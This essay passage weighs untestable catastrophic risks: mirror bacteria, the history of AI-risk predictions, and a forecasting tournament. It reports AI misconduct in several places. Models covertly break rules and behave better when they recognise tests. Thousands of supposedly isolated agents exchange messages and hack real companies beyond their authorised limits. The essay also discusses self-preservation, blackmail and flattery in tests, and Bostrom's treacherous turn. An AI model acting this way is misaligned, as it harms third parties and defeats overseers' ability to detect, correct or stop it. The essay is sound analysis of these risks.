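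The authors are most confident about bacteriophages, the viruses that kill bacteria. A phage needs its host's machinery to copy it, and mirror machinery could not. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate and one of the authors, told Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) that he was "absolutely 100 percent sure" mirror bacteria would resist normal phages. The *Science* article is more cautious about microbes that eat bacteria and competitors' antibiotics, saying only that mirror bacteria "may" resist them. A 2026 paper, *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets*, supports the point about antibiotics, though its evidence comes from computer models of the molecules.

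Mirror bacteria would also need food. Some common bacteria grow well on nutrients that have no handedness, and by symmetry their mirror versions should too. This weakens the old assumption that mirror bacteria would starve outside a laboratory because most of the sugars and amino acids around them would have the wrong handedness. Indignity's *Beware the backwardteria* quotes the conclusion that such bacteria "would not be intrinsically biocontained". The symmetry argument is strong, but it doesn't show that mirror bacteria would find enough nutrients of this kind while competing with other microbes.

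The last step, worldwide spread, rests entirely on inference and a comparison with invasive species that have few natural enemies. The authors say they "cannot rule out" lethal infections in a large fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They think that drugs and resistant crops could protect some people and places, but that nobody could treat whole ecosystems. They argue that even a mirror bacterium with fewer hosts could do irreversible harm.

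The *Science* article gives no overall probability. Co-author Michael Kay, a biochemist, said there was not enough information for a definitive estimate, according to IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity*. Reasonable people could reach very different estimates. Suppose somebody has built a mirror bacterium and it has escaped. Four steps remain: evading immune systems, evading predators, finding food and spreading. If each has an 80% chance, the chance of all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If each has a 30% chance, the result is below 1%. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, but they are not. Reversed handedness is what would let the bacterium evade both immune systems and predators, so evidence that it works against one is a reason to expect it to work against the other.

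### The scientists who changed their minds

Several of the scientists who later warned about mirror bacteria had once wanted to make mirror cells. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest research for the US National Science Foundation to fund, and mirror bacteria became a leading candidate. "Everybody thought this was cool," John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute said in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026). He also recalled that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was in the room. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, shared a grant for the work, worth $3 million according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*.

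Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that studied catastrophic risks, was funding Kevin Esvelt of MIT to examine biological dangers. In 2022 he took his concern about mirror bacteria to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman consulted immunologists and ecologists in the same hope. By late 2023 a group was asking experts to refute the claim that mirror cells would threaten human existence. Nobody persuaded the group that the claim was wrong, and many who had started as sceptics became authors.

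This change of mind deserves some weight, because scientists have strong reasons not to condemn research that funds their laboratories and would be less likely to do so on a weak argument.

But the 38 authors did not reach their view independently. They heard the same argument from a small group of people, and anyone who remained unconvinced had no reason to sign. The argument also depends most on claims about the immune system, and giving up a project does not make a synthetic biologist an authority on that subject.

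The immunologist Timothy Hand's account is more informative because he explained what changed his mind, so other immunologists can check his reasoning without having to trust him. He first thought that antibodies could bind to any shape, so the handedness of an invader would not matter. Then he realised that the body has to detect an infection before it makes many of those antibodies, and that it uses chiral receptors to detect it.

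Some critics have a stake too. Zhu's laboratory makes mirror molecules, and *Nature* published his article with a note that he had competing interests. But Kay develops mirror-image drugs and supports the warning, so a person's work doesn't reliably predict which side they take.

### The case against the alarm

Zhu thinks mirror bacteria are much too distant to justify limits on research today. His group took nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. A mirror cell would need hundreds or thousands of different components, many not yet characterised, all working together. When he wrote in September 2025, no one could assemble even an ordinary self-replicating cell from parts of living ones. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) quotes an expert who takes the threat "not at all" seriously because nobody has come close to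 making mirror life. These are good reasons to doubt that the danger is urgent, but they have no bearing on what a mirror bacterium would do if someone made one.

Other objections concern immunity. Zhu cites a letter from Ratmir Derda and other scientists about glycans, the complex carbohydrates found on cells. Glycans occur in both left-handed and right-handed forms, even in ordinary disease-causing microbes, and the immune system can recognise both. Mirror bacteria might therefore provoke a stronger response than mirror proteins do on their own. Purvesh Khatri, an immunologist at Stanford, stressed in slides for the National Academies that the immune system has a memory and keeps adapting throughout life (Khatri, in *A translational immunologist's perspective on mirror organism*).

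Some direct evidence supports this view. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* describes a vaccine made from the outer coating of the anthrax bacterium, which naturally consists of right-handed amino acids. The vaccine produced antibodies that helped immune cells swallow the bacteria. But antibody responses that need help from T cells, another part of the immune system, would probably fail against mirror proteins. The immune system would therefore probably detect mirror bacteria to some extent, but its response might still be too weak to stop an infection.

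Andrew Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, doubts that mirror bacteria would thrive. He told Scientific American that they would be at a severe competitive disadvantage (*Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*). Adamala and colleagues agree that mirror bacteria would have a harder time finding food, but think that having fewer enemies might make up for it.

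An example with invented numbers shows what this disagreement depends on. Ordinary bacteria in a pond double every day, and viruses and predators kill half of them, so their number stays the same. A mirror version finds less food and grows by only 20% a day. If 5% of the mirror bacteria die each day, their number is multiplied by

1.20 × 0.95 = 1.14

and doubles in a little over five days. If 20% die, the multiplier is 0.96 and they slowly disappear. Nobody has measured either rate for a mirror bacterium, so biologists can reasonably expect either outcome.

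Zhu's remaining objection is that restrictions could block useful work. Mirror-image drugs last longer in the body and provoke milder immune reactions, and dozens are in development. He also suggests that mirror enzymes could break down plastic waste. He compares a ban now to banning alternating current long before cities had electricity, or gene cloning long before it produced insulin. But both of those technologies turned out well, and someone who favors restrictions could just as easily cite one that didn't, such as CFCs.

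The two sides are closer than this comparison suggests. Adamala and colleagues want to prohibit mirror organisms and some of the components closest to them, but they want no new restrictions on making mirror proteins and nucleic acids for medicine. The hardest dispute is over mirror ribosomes, mirror versions of the machinery cells use to make proteins. Adamala opposes building them because she thinks they would bring researchers too close to making a living mirror cell, while Zhu wants to build one to speed up drug discovery. A ban on mirror bacteria would sacrifice few benefits, since Adamala and colleagues think other methods can supply nearly all of them. A ban on mirror ribosomes would sacrifice more, so it needs a stronger case that the danger is real.

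### What researchers can test safely

Adamala and colleagues recommend studying how the immune system responds to isolated mirror molecules, which cannot multiply. Researchers could test some of the other steps in a similar way.

| Question | A safe test | Result that would support the critics | Result that would support the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would immune systems notice? | Expose immune cells to mirror molecules, including glycans | A strong response | Little or no response |
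| Would predators digest them? | Give mirror molecules to microbes that eat bacteria | They break the molecules down | The molecules pass through intact |
| Is there enough food? | Measure nutrients without handedness in bodies, soil and water | Too little in most places | Plenty in many places |

These results could change people's estimates a good deal but would not settle the question, because a living cell presents many molecules at once and can grow and evolve. Adamala and colleagues oppose making whole mirror bacteria even in a secure laboratory and with bacteria designed to die outside it. Evolution or human error might defeat this safeguard, accidents happen in the most secure laboratories, and someone else could make a version without the safeguard. If they are right about the danger, one failed experiment could cause irreversible harm.

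Biologists also lack natural evidence like the cosmic rays that reassured physicists about colliders. Zhu raises the possibility that mirror organisms already exist on Earth. Finding them would be very reassuring, because they would have lived alongside ordinary life without destroying it, but the scientific consensus is that there are none.

Both sides could be clearer about what would change their minds. Adamala and colleagues say they would reconsider if "compelling evidence" of safety appeared, but their *Science* article doesn't say how strong an immune response would count as compelling. Zhu names a technical milestone at which governments should review the rules, but he doesn't name a biological result that would persuade him that mirror bacteria are dangerous. Esvelt told Ornes that no one had seriously challenged the claim that mirror life could wipe out everything. The lack of a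 serious challenge is weaker support for the claim than it sounds, because the most direct test is off limits.

### Many statements and no ban

Nearly 100 researchers signed a statement after the anniversary conference at Asilomar in February 2025, saying that nobody should create mirror life. Scientists have since discussed the warning at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, the University of Manchester and the US National Academies. Participants in Paris largely agreed that nobody should make mirror organisms, but researchers still disagree about which earlier steps toward them to restrict.

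Official bodies have mostly taken the same position. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror organisms. Experts convened by the British government's science office recommended preventing development of mirror organisms that can replicate. Germany's biosafety commission called for a broad debate and supported continued work on mirror molecules. In February 2026 an American and a Chinese policy organisation jointly said that such organisms should never be created. The following month, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers published a brief on the risks and called for clear "red lines".

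Funders have more immediate influence. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and several other American funders have said they will not pay for research aimed at making mirror organisms. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, Britain's main public research funder, UKRI, has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. None of these measures legally bans making a mirror bacterium, and a laboratory with its own money could ignore them. Some researchers are preparing for that possibility. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* (2026) proposes detecting mirror organisms by the direction in which the light they emit twists.

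According to Think Global Health, no known project now aims to create mirror life, so a prohibition would disrupt very little. A prohibition could become more disruptive once companies had invested in the technology, as in Collingridge's dilemma. Glass said in Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* that he could imagine a future drug company promising to keep its mirror organisms safely contained.

Zhu would rather update the rules as knowledge grows, with a major review when someone first assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from parts of living cells. He expects a mirror cell to be so much harder to make that governments would still have time to act. That milestone may be getting closer. In July 2026 a team led by Adamala announced synthetic cells of ordinary handedness that feed, grow and reproduce, as Zimmer and Hernandez (2026) reported in *The New York Times*. According to Quanta Magazine,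 these cells still die without constant deliveries of food and ribosomes.

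## Artificial intelligence: predictions made before the systems existed

People can now check some of the warnings made about AI before the systems existed. Biologists can't safely do the same for mirror bacteria, because they would have to make one. Nobody has been able to test the most serious warning about AI, that machines more capable than people could escape human control and do irreparable harm. But several of the people who gave that warning also described what weaker machines would do first.

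### Wiener's checkers machine

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that checkers-playing machines had already disproved the common belief that a machine can do only what its makers put into it and will therefore always stay under their control. These were the most successful learning machines of the time. After 10 to 20 hours of practice, such a machine could beat the person who had programmed it, although it was clumsy at finishing off an opponent.

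A learning machine gets better at raising whatever score its makers give it. If the score only roughly matches what they want, a more skilful machine may do more damage. Wiener imagined a military machine that learned from war games and then won a real war "on points" while destroying the country it served. He also described a bottle factory, programmed for maximum output, that might bankrupt its owner by making bottles nobody would buy. He compared these machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants a wish exactly as it is worded.

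The makers could try to switch the machine off, but they would have to notice the problem in time. A machine that works much faster than people may do its damage before anyone understands what it is doing. Wiener compared the makers to a patient whose muscles work but who falls because he cannot feel the position of his legs.

Wiener gave no date or probability for a disaster. But his argument implied that there would be an early warning sign, because weak learning machines should also raise their scores in ways their makers had not intended.

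### An explosion due by 2000

In 1951, Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, expected thinking machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long and to take control "at some stage". Muehlhauser (2012) quotes the passage in *AI Risk & Opportunity*.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good considered a machine that far surpassed every person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

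Whether there is an explosion depends on how quickly the design problems get harder. Suppose the first redesign takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total time is then

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

and an unlimited number of redesigns fits into four years. If every redesign takes two years, progress is merely steady, and if each takes longer than the last, it slows down. Good had no measurements that could show which of these was right.

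Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. He was more accurate about the design, since he expected the machine to use vast artificial neural circuitry and today's leading AI systems are neural networks. Some of Wiener's friends made a narrower forecast in 1960, that machines would play master-level chess within 10 to 25 years. The program Belle earned the American master title in 1983, within that range.

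### A chess robot that resists its off switch

In 2008, when AI filtered spam and recommended films, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that even a chess-playing robot could be dangerous if it was advanced enough. Unless its designers took precautions, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines, copy itself and gather resources. It would not need to fear death or hate anyone to do this, because a robot wins no games when it is off and wins more with more computing power. Staying on and gaining resources would help with almost any other goal too.

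Omohundro's argument applies only to a machine that can plan and understand its own situation. An ordinary chess program cannot represent its off switch, so its failure to defend the switch is not evidence against the argument.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine might hide harmful goals. While it is weak, it has a reason to behave well, because people can retrain it or switch it off if they dislike what it does. It loses that reason once it is strong enough that nobody can stop it. Bostrom called the resulting change in behavior a "treacherous turn".

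Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, thought such worries were premature. He said in 2015 that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. This was a reasonable view for an engineer at the time, when the best systems labelled photographs and played video games, and researchers had little on which to test predictions of danger. But the comparison assumes that people would have plenty of time between landing on Mars and overpopulating it, and Good and Bostrom doubted that people would have that much time with AI.

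### Good behaviour as evidence

Suppose engineers give a 70% probability to a new system being harmless and 20% to its being harmful but clumsy, so that it passes a safety test only one time in ten. They give the remaining 10% to its being harmful and able to recognise the test, in which case it always passes. If the system passes, Bayes' rule gives

P(harmless) = 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.10) ≈ 85%

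The probability that the system is harmful and clumsy falls from 20% to about 2%, but the probability that it is harmful and recognises tests rises from 10% to 12%. Repeating the test a thousand times would reduce the first probability almost to zero and leave the second at 12.5%. The test is worth doing, but good behaviour gives the engineers only limited reassurance if the system may know that they are watching.

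Critics suspect that this prediction can't be tested, because bad behaviour counts as a warning sign and good behaviour may be a disguise. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) give the example of a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office. He could be generous or planning to poison everyone, but they argue that nobody should take the second idea seriously without specific evidence of a plot.

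They are right that being compatible with the facts does not make a theory likely. In the example above, the 10% was a starting assumption, and the system's good behaviour did not justify it. But Bostrom's theory also requires that machines can distinguish a test from real use and that some of them behave worse when they think nobody is testing them, and researchers can look for both.

### What the machines have done

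Programs that learn by trial and reward were exploiting flaws in their scoring rules long before companies sold chatbots. In 1998, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles. In 2004, a Lego robot rewarded for staying on a track learned to move back and forth along one straight section. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues cites both cases to argue that Eliezer Yudkowsky and his institute, MIRI, deserve no special credit for predicting this kind of failure. The commenter is right to credit the earlier researchers, but Wiener had already described the problem in 1960.

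In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They put models in situations where secretly breaking a rule would help them complete a task. OpenAI's o3 did so in 13% of cases, and in 0.4% after the researchers trained it to reason about written rules against deception.

However, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and the researchers found that models that treated it as one broke fewer rules than those that did not. Part of the improvement might therefore disappear outside the laboratory. This is the kind of difference Bostrom's theory requires, but it also has a less sinister explanation. A model may have learned that certain situations call for extra care, without having any plan for later.

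The clearest cases of models exceeding their limits came in 2026. That July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks on a computer. From 11 to 13 July, some of them attacked Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *Incident Technical Report* (2026).

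METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and published its findings in August 2026. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the main purpose seemed to be to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. The episode fits both of Wiener's worries, because the agents harmed other people in pursuit of a score and their makers learned of the attack a week after it ended.

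On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that dated back to April, Anadolu Agency (2026) reported. Malicious software from one model, Claude Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Anthropic had configured the tests incorrectly, so the models may have mistaken real targets for practice ones. This makes the case weaker evidence that the models are willing to break rules.

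In September the UK's AI Security Institute reported tests of an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, run in a complete simulation with the safeguards against hacking switched off. According to The Next Web (2026), Astra carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both figures count completed attacks, so some of the increase may come from Astra's greater skill. Reuters (2026) reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved the next version because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

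### Scoring the predictions

People who warned about AI also made mistakes. A commenter on MIRI's *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* lists several by Yudkowsky, who mocked attempts to build AI from neural networks and played down the importance of computing power. Today's language models are large neural networks trained with enormous computing power.

The same commenter notes that old comparisons with the sorcerer's apprentice suggested it would be hard to make a machine that simply did what people wanted, so helpful language models came as a surprise. This also counts against Wiener, who used the same story. Today's chatbots usually understand a request as the speaker meant it. Bostrom partly answered this objection in 2014, when he wrote that a machine might know exactly what its makers meant and still pursue the goal they had actually given it. But anyone who expected AI this capable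 to be much less cooperative was wrong.

| Date and author | Prediction | What has been observed | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951, Turing | Machines will take control "at some stage" | They have not | Neither side, as he gave no date |
| 1960, Wiener | Learning machines will raise their scores in ways that defeat the purpose | Simulated cyclist in 1998, OpenAI's agents in 2026 | The warning, though engineers who saw no catastrophe coming also expected it |
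| 1965, Good | An ultraintelligent machine will probably exist by 2000 | None did | Sceptics about dates |
| 1965, Good | It will use artificial neural circuitry | Leading systems are neural networks | Neither side |
| 2000s, Yudkowsky | Neural networks and computing power will matter less than clever algorithms | They mattered a great deal | His critics |
| 2008, Omohundro | Advanced machines will break into other computers and resist shutdown | Real break-ins in 2026; self-preservation in staged tests | The warning, in part |
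| 2014, Bostrom | Harmful machines will behave well while people can still correct them | Models broke fewer rules when they recognised a test | The warning, in part; nobody has seen a treacherous turn |
| 2015, Ng | Worrying about evil AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars | Break-ins led companies to pause work within 11 years | The warning on timing, but his claim was too vague to score |

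The predictions about behaviour have been more accurate than those about dates and methods, but most of the successes also fit milder views. Someone who thinks AI will never threaten humanity can still accept that programs exploit badly written scoring rules. The break-ins that Omohundro predicted are more informative, because in 2015 few sceptics would have predicted that hundreds of programs would attack a real company without any person asking them to. Nobody wrote down a probability for such an attack at the time, so the likelihood ratio is a matter of judgement.

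### The charge that the theory cannot fail

Barnett and his co-authors criticize a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that any superintelligent AI built with methods like today's would have goals unlike ours and would kill everyone while pursuing them. Barnett and his co-authors run an AI company, Mechanize, and say their critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer. Yudkowsky and Soares do too, because they have built their careers on the warning.

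The three critics want a theory that makes predictions about the weaker AI systems people can study. They don't need to see a dangerous superintelligence first, but they say that Yudkowsky and Soares offer only parables and explanations after the fact. They add that the theory would "most naturally predict" that people would catch AI plotting to kill everyone, yet millions use it every day and almost nobody does.

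The fact that today's chatbots have not attempted a takeover is almost no evidence for or against the version of the theory that Bostrom set out. The reply *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* points out that a machine that could not succeed would have no reason to try, particularly if it knew that people were testing it. Both sides therefore expected today's chatbots not to make an attempt.

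Yudkowsky answers the demand for earlier predictions by arguing that an outcome can be easier to foresee than the path to it. A beginner who plays a chess master can be sure of losing without knowing a single move in advance. But the beginner knows this from the results of many earlier games. Nobody has a record of contests between people and superintelligent machines, so confidence about their outcome has to come from the theory alone.

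The charge is therefore strongest against people who say that disaster is almost certain. They claim to understand these systems very well, and that understanding should produce some surprising and correct predictions before any disaster. Yudkowsky's record on neural networks is a reason to doubt that he has such an understanding. Someone who says only that disaster is possible and worth preventing needs just a plausible mechanism and no good reason to rule it out.

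People who expect AI to turn out well have not tested their forecast either. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask optimists how humanity will survive. They identify four main possibilities and a difficulty with each.

| How humanity survives | The difficulty |
|---|---|
| Science never produces extremely powerful AI | Progress has been fast, and companies are spending heavily to continue it |
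| People ban it | Each country and company gains by carrying on while the others stop |
| Powerful AI has goals that leave people alive | Its goals may conflict with ours over resources and over our attempts to control it |
| People can detect and disable dangerous systems | The stronger the system, the more reliable the safeguards must be |

Only one of the four has to come true, which favors the optimists. But one cause could prevent several of them at once. For instance, a race between companies would make a ban less likely and safeguards worse.

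The philosophers say their approach shifts the burden of proof to sceptics. A sceptic may object that nobody has to explain how humanity will survive every imagined danger. That is true of dangers with no evidence behind them, such as the possibility that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Loss of control over AI remains unproven, but the experiments and incidents of 2025 and 2026 provide some evidence for it. A post called *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* still calls existential risk from AI an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. One reader replied that keeping the status quo is also a decision, which someone has to make with whatever evidence exists.

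### Evolution, upbringing and human vices

Yudkowsky and Soares use an analogy with evolution to support their claim that AI will develop strange goals. Evolution selected our ancestors for having descendants, yet people ended up enjoying ice cream, which nobody could have predicted from the selection process. They expect training to produce similar surprises in AI.

According to Barnett and his co-authors, the analogy is weak because evolution can change only the genome, which holds far less information than a brain and nothing that a person learns during life. Developers train AI by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all of a network's internal settings to reduce its errors. The critics think this is closer to how a brain learns. For example, a child who grows up where everyone considers lending money at interest immoral will very probably agree.

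This is a good objection to treating evolution as proof. But the power to adjust every setting is less useful than it sounds, because developers don't know what the settings should be. A commenter on the Barnett and colleagues essay points out that developers choose a fairly simple measure of error and let an automatic rule adjust the settings. This gives them detailed control over behaviour in the situations that appear in training. How a system behaves elsewhere depends on what it learned from those situations, and more than one lesson may fit them, just as children sometimes learn to hide what their parents punish instead of learning not to do it.

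The two sides also interpret the same misbehaviour differently. Yudkowsky and Soares list six examples of "alien" tendencies in AI models, including resorting to blackmail in tests, cheating at programming, flattering users and praising Hitler. Barnett and his co-authors reply that these behaviours are rare and that all of them are human vices, which one would expect from systems trained on human writing.

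The examples look more human than alien, but neither side said beforehand what would count as an alien motive, and almost any misbehaviour resembles something people have done. The distinction also matters less than either side suggests, because, as another commenter on the essay observed, one person with far more power than everyone else could be disastrous simply by being selfish.

The rarity of harmful behavior depends on the setting. Most conversations with chatbots are harmless, but well over half of the agents took part in the Hugging Face incident. Agents that can read one another's messages may not fail independently, so a low rate of harm in single conversations could be a poor guide to what a large group will do.

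### Learning from mistakes

The most practical disagreement is over whether people can make AI safe in the usual way, by building it, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. Barnett and his co-authors point to cars and aircraft, which became much safer this way, and to OpenAI's models, which grew far more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 without anyone finding a general solution. They expect AI to pass through many stages between helpless and all-powerful, and give Microsoft as an example of something in between, since it is already hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They think people could notice and correct problems at each stage.

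Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can test their methods only on AI too weak to kill everyone, but that the methods must then work the first time on AI that could. They compare slow progress in AI to raising dragons, which will be just as dangerous once grown, however long that takes.

An example with invented numbers shows what this depends on. Suppose a line of AI systems has 20 serious faults. Eighteen of them show up while the systems are weak, and developers remove half of the remaining visible ones with each new version. After five versions the number left is

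18 × 0.5⁵ + 2 ≈ 2.6

The developers have removed nearly 90% of the faults, but most of what remains is the two faults that appear only in stronger systems. If the damage from those two is repairable, five more versions may fix them, but if it is permanent, removing the other faults will not have helped.

Gradual progress may expose hidden faults one at a time and make the first serious failure small enough to survive. Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss this too quickly with an analogy to raising dragons, which nobody has ever done. But safety is not guaranteed to improve steadily. In the British tests, the newer of the two models attacked unauthorised targets more often than the older one, even though companies had spent years finding and fixing problems.

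### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose a more developed alternative to both views. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to be very large but to take decades because businesses, laws and habits change slowly. They also think people can stay in control of AI without a technical breakthrough.

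Some writers call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system acts against its makers' intentions and causes a disaster, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could show whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled whether it would. A 10% chance of nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because no measurement today would settle whether the war will happen. Under this definition, calling a risk speculative is a reason to investigate it rather than ignore it.

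"AI as Normal Technology" expects safety mainly because organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before it controls a factory. The paper regards deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, use other AI to detect lies, and rely on ordinary protections such as computer security if the model still misbehaves.

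But some of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples show that a system can pass its early tests and still be unfit for its next use. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's trials but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. The makers of an early Bing chatbot evidently did not expect long conversations, in which it behaved erratically. Narayanan and Kapoor use such failures to explain why people adopt AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences.

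The 2026 incidents fit some parts of the essay's account better than others. It predicted that agents trained to maximise a single score would be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended real situations, which looks doubtful now that agents have broken into real companies. They did so during testing, which was supposed to catch such behaviour before it could hurt anyone. But the makers responded much as the essay predicted. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August, according to Axios (2026), and later withheld a model it could have sold.

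In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid progress, disputes the essay. It rejects the claim that limits and monitoring are enough to control an AI that does not share people's goals. The Hugging Face attack slightly supports the group's position, because the limits failed and the monitoring was late. However, OpenAI could still contain the agents once it knew what they were doing.

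### From crossed limits to lost control

The incidents of 2026 are better evidence than the earlier blackmail and self-preservation tests, because the victims were real and no experimenter had written a story to tempt the models. They show that capable models sometimes cross limits their developers set, and can do so effectively, and that developers may not notice for days.

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic are much weaker evidence that AI will escape control altogether. The agents were taking part in hacking tests, so breaking into computers was close to what people had asked them to do, and an agent that books travel might never do it. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* warns against "evidence mismatch", which is using evidence for one claim to support another. People would lose control for good only if they also could not stop the agents after discovering them, and if the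 agents had resources of their own and some reason to keep going, none of which was true in these incidents.

Suppose someone thinks that incidents like these had an 80% chance of happening by now if AI is heading for a loss of control, and 40% if it is not. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so a person who had put the probability of a loss of control at 10% would raise it to about 18%, and a person who had put it at 1% would raise it to about 2%. Someone who considers the incidents equally likely either way would not change their estimate.

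The attacks are also slight evidence against the idea that these particular models were waiting for a better time to act, because a machine following Bostrom's strategy would avoid attacking a well-known company while its makers could still retrain it. The behaviour looks more like the crude pursuit of a score that Wiener described, which people have a better chance of correcting because they can see it.

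Narayanan and Kapoor would expect models to break fewer rules in tests over the next few years because companies fix the problems they find. Bostrom's argument leads to the same prediction, but because models will get better at recognising tests. The two explanations differ over how models behave when they cannot tell they are being tested. Researchers can compare how models behave when they recognise a test and when they don't, as Apollo Research and OpenAI did in 2025. If rule-breaking falls equally in both cases, that favours Narayanan and Kapoor, and if it falls only when models recognise the test, that favours Bostrom. This comparison will become harder as models improve, because researchers will need tests that the models still mistake for real use.

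## A tournament to forecast human extinction

If no experiment can yet show whether a technology will cause a catastrophe, people good at predicting other events might still give better estimates than the rest of us. In 2022 researchers from the Forecasting Research Institute, an American group, asked specialists and skilled forecasters how likely AI, nuclear war and other dangers were to wipe out humanity by 2100, and offered them prizes for persuading one another. The two groups disagreed about as much at the end as at the beginning. Nobody can yet check their answers about 2100, but the dates for some of their short-range forecasts have now passed.

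### Who took part

One of the organisers was Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who has spent decades scoring political forecasts against what happened. In his earlier tournaments, a small group consistently made more accurate forecasts than everyone else, and he called them superforecasters. Most are not specialists in the subjects they forecast. Their records come from questions about elections, wars and economies whose answers were known fairly quickly.

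Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving judgments of existential risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because forecasters get feedback too slowly and short-range questions that can serve as proxies for the long-range outcome are hard to find.

The 169 participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 specialized in AI, and the rest worked on biological, nuclear, climate or general risks. The experts were not a cross-section of their fields, since about 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a charitable movement in which many people consider AI one of the greatest dangers.

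The tournament ran from June to October 2022. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and then joined teams that mixed the two. In the last stage they read another team's arguments before giving their final answers. The organisers stopped collecting forecasts a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Participants forecast the chances of both catastrophe and extinction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a catastrophe had to kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. People in bunkers or on remote islands would survive most wars and epidemics, so a technology can be dangerous even if it is unlikely to cause extinction. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the superforecasters'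 median forecast for a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 2.13%, more than five times their figure for extinction.

### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check

No one would be alive to collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, and a prize for correctly predicting survival could not be paid until 2100. The organisers instead paid participants for persuasive arguments, for accuracy on short-range questions, and for correctly predicting other participants' answers, a method called reciprocal scoring.

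*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic version of the method. The organiser recruits people with good forecasting records and divides them into two separate groups. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast, and closer predictions earn larger prizes.

This can encourage forecasters to copy the crowd. Karger and his co-authors imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. They win only if all three give the same answer, so they could all win by saying zero. But suppose Anna always does the serious work, and Bob and Charlie know that one of the three does. Bob and Charlie can then win only by answering 500 million, so they have to do the work too.

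A forecaster might also hold back useful information because the other team may not have it. Large teams reduce this temptation. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a document, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Friends on opposite teams could still agree on their answers in advance, so organisers need to conceal who is on which team.

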